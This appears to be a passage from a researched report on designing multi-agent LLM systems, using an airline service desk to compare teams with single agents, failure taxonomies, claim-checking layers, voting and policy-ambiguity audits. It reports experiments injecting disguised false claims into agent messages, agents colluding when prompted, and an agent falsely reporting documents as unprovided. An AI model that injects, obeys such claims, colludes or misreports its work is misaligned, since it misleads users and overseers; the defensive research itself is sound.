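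A designer should not multiply a measured error rate by either number, because nothing in the study supports using them to forecast errors this way. If the airline did this with a 2% rate of misread cabin classes, it would expect errors in a third of its requests.

### Three rules of thumb

The best-supported rule is to use a team when agents can work on parts of the task separately, and a single agent when each step depends on the one before. The effects were large and the mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from two benchmarks, and designers have to judge for themselves whether a task splits. The complexity score that Kim and colleagues assign to each benchmark doesn't help, because it is nearly the same for Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419). The score also depends partly on how much teams lost on each benchmark, so it can't be an independent predictor.

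Another rule is that tasks with many tools suit teams less well, but the evidence for this is thin. The study has one tool count per benchmark, so it compares only six tool counts. Two of its results also go against the rule. On WorkBench, which has by far the most tools, the all-to-all team did slightly better than a single agent. On Terminal-Bench, which has the fewest, the orchestrated team did 19% worse than a single agent.

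The best-known rule is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold comes from two terms in the statistical model, which measures everything in standard deviations from the average. The effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236b, where b is the single agent's success rate in those units. The effect is zero at b = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

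Neither number is reliable. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.487). The 0.236 has a p-value of 0.004, but this rises to 0.105 after correcting for the similarity of results on the same benchmark. With the same correction, the p-value of the corresponding term for tools rises from 0.002 to 0.205. The single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor of success in general. This shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too, though Kim and colleagues treat it as confirmation of the 45% rule.

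The researchers also checked the rule on 16 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and it predicted the direction of the change in 15. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which improved from 65% to 70%. The check used the best score from four teams for each pair, which will often beat a single score by luck because each score came from only 20 tasks and had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. When only the orchestrated team is counted, five of the nine pairs below 45% improved, two stayed level and two got worse.

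Results with three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus give the rule some support. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started at 36% and 34%, and their best teams gained 14 points each. GPT-5.2 started at 45%, and its best team gained three points.

The full statistical model is a poor substitute for a trial. It explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to, and a version that uses only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. Kim and Liu (2026) write in a company blog post, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, that the statistical model picks the best arrangement for 87% of "unseen tasks", but in the paper these are unseen configurations on benchmarks it already covers. For the three newer language models, it picked the hybrid team every time, though that team was never the best.

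### A test on customer service

None of the six benchmarks includes a customer. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Their multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that made every tool call, and a policy advisor. All three ran on the same model as the single agent. In each run, the team could generate up to four times as many tokens as the single agent did in a fairly long run.

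The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the checks for technical faults, and tied in the other. On the airline tasks, GPT-5-mini fell from 75% to 58% and Gemini 3 Flash from 81% to 55%. The tie was GPT-5-nano, which scored 43% alone and 45% in the team, a difference within the margin of error. In two telecom combinations, the single agent scored well below 45%, so the rule predicted a gain, but the team lost 13 and 22 points. The rule was right in the ten combinations above 45%, but always using one agent would have been right in those ten too.

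About three quarters of the average loss came from runs in which the team ran out of tokens before it finished. Yang and Shi removed the token limit for three of the combinations. The team caught up with the single agent in one, using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens, still trailed by ten points in another, and remained tied in the third. The policy advisor did not noticeably prevent forbidden changes either. In 1,950 runs each, the single agents made a forbidden change in 55 and the teams in 43, a difference that could be chance. The single agents failed to make a required change in 126 runs, and the teams in 268.

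The team had a serious design fault, because its orchestrator never received descriptions of the database agent's tools. Only 25% of the orchestrator's orders to change a record went through as written, and some orders named tools that did not exist. A fix raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with it. A better-designed team would probably lose by a smaller margin.

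One single agent followed the team's routine of planning, checking the policy and reviewing each action. On the telecom tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it scored 36%, against 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. It had the tool descriptions, which explains part of its advantage over the team. The result still suggests that an airline can have a separate policy check without a separate agent.

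This experiment used small or inexpensive models. When Yang and Shi changed the model that played the customer, GPT-5-nano's airline team gained ten points, the only clear gain in the study.

Other comparisons favour a single agent, though less directly. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compares one model with a team of telemetry, terrain, risk and planning agents in making decisions for a simulated Mars rover. The team was slower and no more accurate. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says performance drops by nearly half when two of the best coding agents share a job.

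Some designers let software search for the best arrangement of agents. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) found that the resulting teams often work only on the kind of task used in the search. A team that one method had optimised for true-or-false questions scored 0.6% on multiple-choice legal questions, while a team optimised for the legal questions scored 63.5%. The agents' roles mattered more than their connections. Using roles from another subject cut accuracy by 9 to 19 points, while using connections from another subject changed it by −5 to +3 points. Designers should probably spend more time on agents' roles than on their connections.

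### Where large teams succeed

Kim and colleagues expected teams to reach a hard limit at three or four agents. In their data, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and they projected about 157 turns for a team of ten. With a fixed budget, this growth means each agent can do little reasoning.

Much larger teams have since outperformed single agents. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch without internet access. On the benchmark's five hardest programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

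These teams have no orchestrator. Each agent reads the current state of the project, announces which part it will work on, writes and tests that part, and merges it into a shared copy of the code. The software flags conflicting edits, and agents record useful findings and failed attempts where the others can search for them. This avoids the bottleneck of a central agent that has to understand everything, and the risk that such an agent spreads its own errors to all the others.

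The experiment fixed the time but not the amount of computation, so 128 agents could use far more computation than one. It therefore does not show that a team does better than a single agent with the same amount of computation. But time may matter more to someone with a deadline. The 128-agent team passed 30% of the pandoc tests within half an hour, while the single agent had not reached that level after two hours. The gains also shrank as the team grew, with the increase from 128 to 1,024 agents adding only four points.

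*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) analyzes figures that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol and finds that total token output grew more slowly than the number of agents on two benchmarks. The fitted curves imply that 16 agents wrote about 4.5 times as many tokens as one agent on the first benchmark and 7.4 times as many on the second. The paper cautions that data for one, four and 16 agents are too few to establish a general law.

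*WybeCoder* (2026) comes closer to a comparison at equal effort. It describes a GPT-5 system that writes code with a proof of correctness. A designer can use a given number of model calls on one long run, or divide them between two copies of the system and keep whichever solution works. For a team that splits a proof into smaller goals, one long run was better up to about 1,200 calls. For an agent working step by step, it was better only up to about 22. The team could therefore make good use of many more calls in a single run.

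Large teams can also succeed at research. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains from adding agents, up to 128, with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Older designs levelled off or got worse as they grew, which the paper attributes to agents having to read too much of one another's output. Agents in the new design read little of it. Adding an agent that failed at every step did almost no harm, because it published nothing and no other agent was waiting for it. The test did not cover the separate danger of an agent publishing a convincing false statement.

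These successes fit the first rule of thumb. A large program has many parts that agents can build at the same time, and tests show whether each part works before it joins the rest. A failed attempt wastes computing time, but the team can discard it. By contrast, a customer-service request usually has few separate parts, and a wrong booking affects a passenger immediately.

### Choosing for the airline desk

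A designer can settle the question in four steps.

1. Build the single agent first. At the airline, it would have the whole policy and all the booking tools. The team should run it several times on each of a set of realistic requests and record its pass^k, its forbidden changes and its cost.
2. See whether the work splits. To change a flight, the desk has to read the reservation, check the rule and then make the booking, in that order. There is little for a second agent to do in the meantime.
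3. Look for other reasons to divide the work, such as a deadline or more material than one model can handle. The airline's policy fits in a prompt, and most requests involve a single reservation. If the concern is that one agent has too much power over refunds, a guard can limit its tool calls.
4. If a team still looks promising, test it against the single agent on the same requests and with the same budget. Every agent that plans an action needs the descriptions of the tools. Small gains need many requests to confirm. On the airline tasks, Yang and Shi ran 50 requests three times each, and their margins of error were still 8 to 11 points.

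Based on the evidence so far, the airline should replace its four agents with one. A single agent would have no handoffs in which "basic economy" could become "economy", although it could still misread the record. It would also be less likely to apply both readings of the upgrade clause to the same passenger, but it would still have to choose between them.

The answer would change if a storm cancelled forty flights, because thousands of passengers would need new bookings at once. Most of their cases would be separate, so the airline could run many copies of the single agent side by side, with no orchestrator and no discussion between them. The copies would compete for the same seats, so each would need to hold a seat in the booking system before offering it to a passenger.

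## Checking what agents tell one another

An organisation that uses several agents has to check the messages they exchange. Before adding checks, engineers should find out how their system fails, since checking messages won't help if the orchestrator assigned the wrong task.

### A list of fourteen failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a widely used list of failures called MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

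- System design covers five modes. An agent ignores the task description or its own role, repeats steps, loses the conversation history, or doesn't know when to stop.
- Inter-agent misalignment covers six. An agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask for clarification, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores another agent's input, or acts against its own reasoning.
- Task verification covers three. The team stops too early, skips or only half completes a check, or approves a wrong result.

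The list has no failure mode for a simple factual error. If the airline's intake agent misreads "basic economy" as "economy", the closest match is the failure mode for a missing later check, because no other agent compared the cabin class with the reservation record.

The researchers built their categories from what they saw in more than 150 traces, which are full records of runs. The traces came from five systems and averaged more than 15,000 lines. Three annotators then applied the draft list separately to five traces and hardly agreed, scoring 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After rewriting, merging and splitting the definitions, they scored 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five traces. The paper's main figure, 0.88, is the average of these two rounds. People who worked out the definitions together can therefore apply them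 consistently, but newcomers might agree less.

People labelled only a small part of the data, and a language model labelled the rest. In a comparison with the human annotators, OpenAI's o1 found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that the current collection of 1,642 traces also has machine labels.

### Why the percentages differ between versions

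The paper has appeared in several versions with different shares for the three groups.

| Version | Traces | Frameworks | System design | Misalignment | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 151 | 5 | 37.2% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| April 2025 | over 200 | 7 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 21.3% |
| October 2025 | 1,642 | 7 | about 44% | about 32% | about 24% |

These are shares of all the failures that the annotators or the model marked, and one run can contain several, so the shares depend on which systems and tasks the researchers included. Between the first two versions of the paper, Cemri and colleagues added two frameworks. In their comparison of failure rates, they also switched another framework, AG2, from school mathematics to olympiad problems, and its failure rate rose from 15% to 41%. Harder problems can easily change the kinds of failure as well as their number.

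Some later papers still use older MAST figures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives the April 2025 shares. An engineer cannot infer from any version what share of failures to expect in a different system, so it is better to use MAST as a checklist and label one's own runs.

A person should review some of those labels. In a test described in *MAESTRO* (2026), several models compared the same final answers with the same correct answers, and sometimes gave different detailed causes for the same failure.

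*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to investigations by three newer models. One of MAST's 14 failure modes, approving a bad result, appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap follows from the definition, because a failed run has a bad result for an agent to approve. But the figures also show that a checking step is not enough, since it often passes wrong work.

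*The Ineliminable Anchor* matches each of the three groups to a place for a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the test for whether the joint work is complete. The remedies below all act at the handoffs or on the answers that agents exchange, so they will do little about a badly written role or a missing stopping rule.

### Agents that hold private information

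Most of the systems behind MAST have agents that work for one organisation towards one goal. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that hold documents, passwords and instructions that the others cannot see. Some worked for the same side, while others represented buyers and sellers with opposing interests. From more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, the researchers drew up a list of 20 failure modes in four groups:

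- Discovery and delegation (five modes) covers failures to find or use what another agent can offer.
- Grounding and consistency (five) covers false beliefs about what others hold, and records that should match but don't.
- Verification (four) covers claims that an agent accepts without checking, and contradictions that it notices and then ignores.
- Conduct and fidelity (six) covers acts against the interests of the agent's own side or against the rules, such as leaking a confidential price or colluding with other bidders.

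One grounding failure is "confident false missing", in which an agent reports that a document is unavailable when another agent has it. In one run, a lead agent had to compare market-share figures for an antitrust case. A technical specialist agent had an expert's report and a financial analyst agent had the sales data. The lead's directory listed both agents, but it contacted neither. Its final memo listed the report and the data as "not reviewed because not provided", so a lawyer reading it would probably conclude that the client had failed to send them. The memo still earned 75% of the available marks, because the scoring covered only the finished document and not how the agents had worked together.

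Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but in every run they accepted one another's factual claims without checking a source. In one scenario, a team needed a recent football result and only one agent had internet access. That agent's built-in browsing tool failed, so it told a colleague that it could not look anything up. It never tried the command line, which worked for another agent in the same role, and the team scored zero.

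Shekkizhar and colleagues tagged most of the traces with automated tools and checked the important tags by hand. They present the list as evidence of which failures occur, but not of how often. At the airline desk, the conduct group will matter once passengers send their own AI assistants to negotiate, because those assistants have a reason to describe their passenger's case favourably. The grounding and verification groups already apply, because the eligibility agent receives only what the intake agent passes on.

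### Asking for clarification at the handoff

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a module that asks for clarification when a message between agents is unclear. They first labelled errors in 824 logs of messages between agents and found four types. In 37% of cases, the sender passed on a wrong or garbled result. In 29%, the message left out something the receiver needed. In another 27%, the two agents used a name or variable to mean different things, and in the remaining 7%, the receiver lacked the skill for the job.

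AgentAsk is a small language model that reads each message together with the task, the identities of the sender and receiver, and their recent exchanges. It either lets the message through or writes a short question and chooses which of the two agents should answer it. The rest of the system stays the same.

The module learned in two stages when to ask a question. It first imitated a stronger model's decisions on logged handoffs, many of which needed no question. Reinforcement learning then gave it +1 for a question that settled the matter, −1 if it needed to ask again, and 0 for staying silent. The expected reward for a question was therefore positive only when the question was more likely than not to settle the matter. Other reward terms penalised frequent questions and rewarded a correct final answer, with the reward for a correct answer given more weight as training went on.

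Lin and colleagues tested AgentAsk in four multi-agent frameworks on mathematics, general knowledge and programming problems. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and AgentAsk ran on a model with about four billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the framework. The "4.69%" in the paper's abstract is the largest average gain when GPT-5 asked the questions. With a different random seed and sampling setting, AgentAsk's average gains were 2.6 to 3.3 points.

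In the three frameworks with detailed cost figures, AgentAsk added 3% to 10% to the cost and 3% to 19% to the running time, although the abstract lists both as below 10%. GPT-5 added 18% to 44% to the cost and 21% to 40% to the time, so the small module is clearly better value for most uses.

Nearly all the gain came from reinforcement learning. After imitation alone, the module improved accuracy by at most about one point on any benchmark. The paper also compares its training method with PPO, a standard one, but the comparison is unusable because all 20 PPO scores match the scores without the module to two decimal places. Either the PPO version never asked a useful question or someone copied the wrong numbers into the table.

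A single question settled 82.5% of the cases with missing information and 75.4% of those with a wrong result, but only 58.3% of the confusions over names and 49.5% of the skill problems. A case counted as settled if no further question was needed, so the answer could still be false.

This limits how well the method can catch a plausible falsehood. The handoff "Passenger holds an economy ticket and wants to move to Friday" is short, clear and complete even if the cabin is wrong, so nothing in it prompts the module to ask a question. If the module asks the intake agent to confirm the cabin, the agent may repeat "economy" from its notes. The question helps only if the agent rechecks the reservation record before answering.

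Asking for clarification does not resolve an ambiguous policy either. If the booking agent asks about the upgrade clause, the eligibility agent will answer with its own reading. AgentAsk can question only those two agents, not a person with authority over the policy.

### Tracking each claim

A message may contain nine true statements and one false one, so accepting or rejecting it as a whole is crude. Xie and colleagues, whose contagion model appeared earlier, also built software that sits between the agents and checks messages claim by claim. It keeps a lineage graph, which records every claim, its source, and the other claims that support or contradict it.

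When an agent sends a message, a language model splits it into separate claims. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, compares each claim with those the layer has already confirmed. It then gives the claim one of three labels:

- Green means that the claim follows from confirmed ones. The layer passes it on.
- Red means that it contradicts a confirmed claim. The layer returns the whole message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it deletes the claim and forwards the rest.
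- Yellow means that the confirmed claims neither support nor contradict it.

The layer's handling of yellow claims depends on the operating mode. In Speed mode, it forwards them with a warning that they are unverified. In Balanced mode, it verifies those from influential agents, such as one that summarises everyone's work, and forwards the others with the warning. In Strict mode, it verifies them all. To verify a claim, the layer looks for outside evidence and prompts a language model for a verdict. A claim that passes becomes green, and one that fails becomes red. The layer forwards unresolved claims with a warning.

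Suppose the layer has confirmed from the reservation record that the passenger holds a basic economy ticket. The intake agent's claim that "the cabin is economy" is then red, and the agent has to correct it. If nobody has loaded the record, the claim is yellow. Speed mode would forward it, and so would Balanced mode unless the designer had marked the intake agent as influential. Strict mode would catch the error if it could search the booking system.

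Xie and colleagues tested the layer in three frameworks by planting one false claim in each run. Some claims were stated plainly, while others included a phrase such as "per company policy" or were presented as an urgent security fix. These disguised claims had corrupted most unprotected runs. The table shows how often the final result was free of the false claim, how often it was also usable, and the average cost of each result that was both.

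| Method | Free of the claim | Also usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. This worked fairly well against plain claims and almost never against disguised ones. AGrail accepts or rejects whole messages, and the control-flow guard checks whether one agent may pass work to another. Both kept out many false claims, mainly by stopping the work. The comparison is a little unfair to the control-flow guard, which doesn't check what the messages contain.

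The paper reports that the layer protected at least 89% of runs on average across frameworks and types of attack. But with the LangGraph framework in Speed mode, it protected only 58.3% of runs when the false claim cited company policy. When the claim was presented as a security fix, the layer protected 76.7% of LangGraph runs in all three modes, so the extra verification made no difference.

An unprotected run in a separate experiment used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds, which suggests that the layer multiplies token use by roughly three to eight and running time by about four to five. Going from Speed to Strict nearly triples token use and produces five more clean runs in every hundred. That could be reasonable for a large refund but not for a seat request.

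The same experiment also tested the layer with parts removed one at a time. When the layer labelled claims but no longer blocked or returned anything, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, against 2.2% with no protection, even though it still used tokens on its checks. A warning therefore does almost nothing against a red claim unless it stops the message. Something similar happened in one of the security scenarios studied by Shekkizhar and colleagues. An analyst correctly objected that the lead agent had isolated the wrong machine, but the lead refused to change it, and the analyst then entered the wrong machine in its own record.

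Results are likely to be weaker in practice. The layer checked claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built for the purpose, and a company's records may be less complete. Speed mode looks nothing up, so its 89% suggests that many of the planted claims contradicted something already confirmed, or that the warnings deterred the agents from using the claims. A new mistake about a passenger may not contradict anything confirmed so far. The main evaluation planted a false claim in every run, so it gives little idea of how often the layer would delay correct messages in ordinary use.

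The worst case is when the verifier confirms a false claim because it is plausible. A later correction will then contradict the record, receive a red label and go back to its sender. A designer can reduce this risk by requiring that claims be confirmed only against databases and other original sources, never against a model's general knowledge.

The layer treats an ambiguous rule as a question of fact. If it confirms the claim that an upgraded ticket can be changed, every later agent has to follow that lenient reading. This would keep the desk consistent, but the first agent to state a reading, or the model that verifies it, would in effect be setting the airline's policy.

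### Voting among repeated attempts

Another remedy is a majority vote. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for example, proposes a system that relies on redundancy and consensus instead of better individual agents. Suppose five agents are each wrong on 5% of requests, each request has one right and one wrong answer, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least three agents are wrong:

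10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

That is about 0.12%, or one request in 860. This is far below 5%, but the improvement depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. In every row of the table below, each agent is wrong on 5% of requests overall.

| How the errors arise | Wrong majority |
|---|---|
| Independently on all requests | 0.12% |
| Independently, but only on the harder half of requests | 0.43% |
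| One error in five is common to all the agents | 1.1% |
| Four agents see the first one's answer and copy it a third of the time | 2.3% |
| Half of the errors are common to all the agents | 2.5% |
| All errors are common to all the agents | 5% |

In the third row, all five agents fail on the same 1% of requests and err independently on the rest. The vote removes most of the independent errors but cannot remove the shared ones, so the error rate is about nine times what the simple calculation predicts. Adding more agents would not bring the error rate below 1%.

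Agents may share errors because they run on the same model, read the same outdated document, or use the same broken tool. In simulated markets, Shekkizhar and colleagues prompted buyer agents to collude. Some models colluded in almost every market and every repeated run, while others always refused. Five copies of one of these models would be unlikely to give independent opinions on whether to collude.

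The earlier results on voting copies and successive number checks support the same conclusion, but they don't include a general rate of shared errors for the table, so each team has to measure its own.

A team can test whether its agents' errors are independent by running the agents separately on requests with known answers and counting how often two of them are wrong together. If each agent is wrong on 5% of requests and the errors are independent, a given pair should both be wrong on about 2.5 of every 1,000 requests. If one error in five is common to all the agents, the figure is about 12. A few hundred requests are too few to distinguish these two rates reliably.

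### When agents hear the other answers first

Voting is also much less reliable if agents see one another's answers before giving their own. The fourth row of the table uses the one-third adoption rate from the small experiment by Niu and colleagues. One agent answers first, and each of the other four copies it a third of the time and otherwise decides independently. The majority is then wrong on 2.3% of requests, about 20 times the rate when all five decide independently. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, because their individual error rates have not changed.

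*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases of conformity among agents estimating the probability of an event. In one, a minority of agents had the better view but gave it up after the others criticized it. In another, a team seeking consensus settled near the midpoint of the range. In the third, a chain of agents produced a confident figure although no later agent had checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These individual cases show that conformity happens, but not how often.

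The simplest protection is to collect every answer before any agent sees another's. Using different models may also help, as may giving agents different sources of information. At the airline desk, one agent could work from the conversation and another from the reservation record. If five agents read the same intake note, they will probably all vote for "economy". Having one of them look up the ticket would be safer and take less computation.

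A vote on an ambiguous rule mostly strengthens the model's existing tendency. If the success rates in Cao's runs on the upgrade clause held exactly, a vote among five independent attempts would raise Kimi-K2-Thinking's rate from 75% to about 90% and lower Mistral-Large-3's from 25% to about 10%. Each model would become more consistent, but the two would usually disagree. Cao's four attempts per model are too few for precise estimates. A split vote is still worth recording, because if agents have the correct facts and divide three to two, the rule may be unclear.

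## Finding the points where a written policy can be read in more than one way

A split vote reveals an unclear rule only after agents have begun to apply it. A company can find many such rules earlier by checking each clause of its policy for places where two careful readers would act differently.

### Why written rules leave gaps

People tend to write policies with typical requests in mind, so the gaps are in the requests they did not foresee. Cao sorts them into five kinds:

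- A scope gap is a situation that the policy never mentions. The airline policy in τ²-bench bans changes to basic economy flights but has no rule on whether a passenger may get round the ban by cancelling and booking again.
- A silent edge case is a boundary that a clause leaves out. Passengers have to supply a payment method when they change flights, but it is unclear whether this applies when the new flight costs the same.
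- Conflicting clauses require different actions in the same situation.
- An implicit precondition is an undefined concept on which a rule depends. An agent should transfer a request that it cannot handle, but "cannot" may mean that the tools don't allow the action or that the policy forbids it.
- Compositional ambiguity arises when two rules are clear separately but the policy does not settle whether an agent may apply one after the other. The question of upgrading a basic economy ticket and then changing the flight is of this kind.

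Cao's catalogue has no confirmed example of conflicting clauses. The one candidate concerned which cancellation reasons travel insurance covers, but Cao concluded that the benchmark's official answer was wrong however the policy is read.

Real policies can be vaguer than the ones in benchmarks. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from Amazon's public return policy, which requires most products to come back in "original or unused condition". The policy does not define "unused", so it is unclear whether two hours of testing would disqualify a pair of headphones. Another clause lists tags, seals and packaging without making clear whether one missing item rules out a refund or only reduces it.

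An employee at a service counter who works from a similar policy has also seen how colleagues handle awkward cases, has some idea of what the company wants, and can ask a supervisor. The company can also review her decision and treat it as a precedent. An agent with only the policy in its prompt has none of this. Unless someone records the answer to a hard case, the agent starts the next conversation with the same text.

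### A two-stage audit

In the first stage of Cao's audit, the auditor reads only the policy and applies four tests to each clause. A clause that fails any of them is a candidate loophole. The table shows the tests applied to the rule "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."

| Test | Question | Problem with the basic economy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the clause cover this situation? | It does not mention a ticket sold as basic economy and later upgraded. |
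| Boundary | Does it settle the edge cases? | A passenger could upgrade, change the flight, and then return to the cheaper cabin. |
| Composition | Does it combine clearly with other clauses? | A separate clause allows cabin changes, but neither clause covers a cabin change followed by a flight change. |
| Assumption | Does it rely on something unstated? | Readers have to guess whether the original cabin or the current one counts. |

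The cabin clause leaves the question open. Its phrase "without changing the flights" could be a condition, as in the strict reading described earlier, or a remark that a cabin change does not require a new flight. Even on the strict reading, an agent can upgrade the cabin in one tool call and change the flight in another, and each call appears to comply when looked at alone.

The second stage checks the candidates against failed runs. The auditor asks whether the agent relied on a particular clause, whether that clause is ambiguous or silent, and whether a competent employee could have defended the same action. If all three are true, the failure reflects a loophole, and the policy needs to be clearer. The auditor leaves out runs in which the simulated customer departed from its script or the agent made a plain procedural mistake. If no reading of the policy allows a task's official answer,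 that answer needs to be replaced. Companies have no official answers to compare with, but they can ask the same three questions about decisions that customers dispute or staff overturn.

In one airline task, a passenger wants to swap a basic economy itinerary with a connection for a nonstop flight on the same day, and is willing to upgrade if necessary. All three models that Cao studied found the two-step route of upgrading the cabin and then changing the flight. GPT-5 wrote that "we cannot change flights unless we first change the cabin to economy". Kimi-K2-Thinking declined, on the grounds that the ban on changing basic economy flights "still applies" after an upgrade. An employee could defend either response from the written policy.

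The official answer in that task is to upgrade and then change the flight, in two tool calls. Each model once made both changes in a single call, which produced the right itinerary but scored zero. GPT-5 passed once in four attempts, and the other two models never passed.

### What the audit found

Cao applied the audit to the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, using records of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Each model attempted every task four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. Reading the text alone turned up 15 loopholes in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Five of the airline loopholes also appeared in failed runs, where they affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Cao found no affected tasks among the 114 in retail.

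An auditor who looked only at failures would have missed the other 12 loopholes, because the current tasks hardly involve them. New requests could involve them, so seven is a minimum for the airline policy.

| Model | Success on the 7 affected tasks | Success on the other 43 | Rise in overall score without the affected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% | 4.5 points |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% | 0.8 points |
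| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% | 0.7 points |

The affected tasks also produced less consistent results. Cao took each model's four attempts at a task and calculated the variance of the passes and failures, which is zero when all four agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The average variance was 0.110 on affected tasks and 0.068 on the others, a ratio of 1.62. In 11 of the 21 combinations of model and affected task, the model passed some attempts and failed others.

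A clause on compensation shows how an agent can fail while following a defensible reading. When a passenger with a delayed flight wants to change or cancel, the agent may offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The clause doesn't make clear whether a passenger who keeps the booking can have one. In one task, the official answer was to give a $150 certificate without changing the flight. In one run, GPT-5 read the change as a requirement, changed the flight, and then issued the same $150 certificate, but the run scored zero because of the extra change. All 12 attempts at that task failed.

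### How far ambiguity explains the low scores

The results come from seven tasks. Each model attempted each task four times, for a total of 28 attempts, but four attempts at one task are much weaker evidence than attempts at four different tasks. GPT-5's low score comes largely from three tasks that it failed every time. It passed 9 of 16 attempts (56%) at the other four.

Some failures had nothing to do with interpretation. At least seven of Kimi-K2-Thinking's 16 failed attempts at the affected tasks ended because of tool errors or missing data. On one of the two upgrade tasks, Mistral-Large-3 never considered an upgrade, and its three failures came from stating a restriction correctly and then breaking it. Inconsistent results are therefore a reason to read the records, but they don't prove that a rule is ambiguous.

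Cao argues that ordinary difficulty should hurt weaker models more, but GPT-5, the strongest of the three, lost the most. This is suggestive, but tasks that every model fails about equally often would also lower the strongest model's score the most. The records of individual runs are better evidence, since they show models citing the same clause to justify opposite actions.

### Why the retail tasks escaped

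In retail, most decisions depend on whether an order's status is "pending" or "delivered". The policy allows an agent to call the order-modification tool only "once per order", but it is unclear whether a failed attempt counts or whether a customer can later cancel or return a modified order. Neither ambiguity affected a run, because a modification moves the order out of the "pending" status and the tools then reject further changes.

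The airline's rules are harder to reduce to one field. A passenger can qualify for cancellation in four ways, and compensation depends on the complaint, any change to the booking, and the passenger's membership, insurance or cabin. Reservations also stay open after a change, so an agent can take several permitted steps in a row. Cao proposes that loopholes cause trouble when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce.

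Cao acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the two parts of this explanation. The airline has both the more complicated policy and the weaker checks, and two domains are too few to tell which matters more. Adding checks to the airline's tools without changing the policy could settle this. The explanation is still plausible because the retail tools visibly block the disputed actions.

The finding that retail is unaffected also depends on how the auditor classifies a problem. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examines the same retail policy and identifies a gap that Cao does not list. The policy allows an exchange only for a "different product option", but the official answer in three tasks is to replace a broken item with an identical one. Choi and colleagues regard this as a missing exception, while under Cao's definitions it could count as a wrong official answer. Cao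 accepts that deciding what a competent employee could defend involves judgment, so a company would do well to have two people audit its policy separately.

The result also doesn't apply to retail in general. A tool can check whether an order has arrived, but no field shows whether headphones are "unused".

### Two tasks, one clause, opposite answers

When Sierra released τ³-bench, it revised 29 airline tasks, including all seven of the affected ones. Cao calculates that a random choice of 29 would include all seven only 1.6% of the time. This is some support for the list, although both efforts probably focused on tasks with puzzling failures.

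The revisions changed the customers' instructions and the official answers but not the policy. In the nonstop-flight task, the customer now asks the agent to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight, and the correct response is to do both. In the other upgrade task, the customer is a passenger with a family emergency whose instructions now include "Under NO circumstances will you upgrade your cabin", and the correct response is to refuse the flight change.

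Cao describes these as opposite positions on the same clause. They were in the original benchmark, because one official answer used the upgrade route and the other ruled it out for a passenger who might have accepted it. The revised answers can both be right, since a passenger who refuses to upgrade cannot use the route. But they still give an agent no rule for a passenger who doesn't know about the route and would gladly pay for the upgrade.

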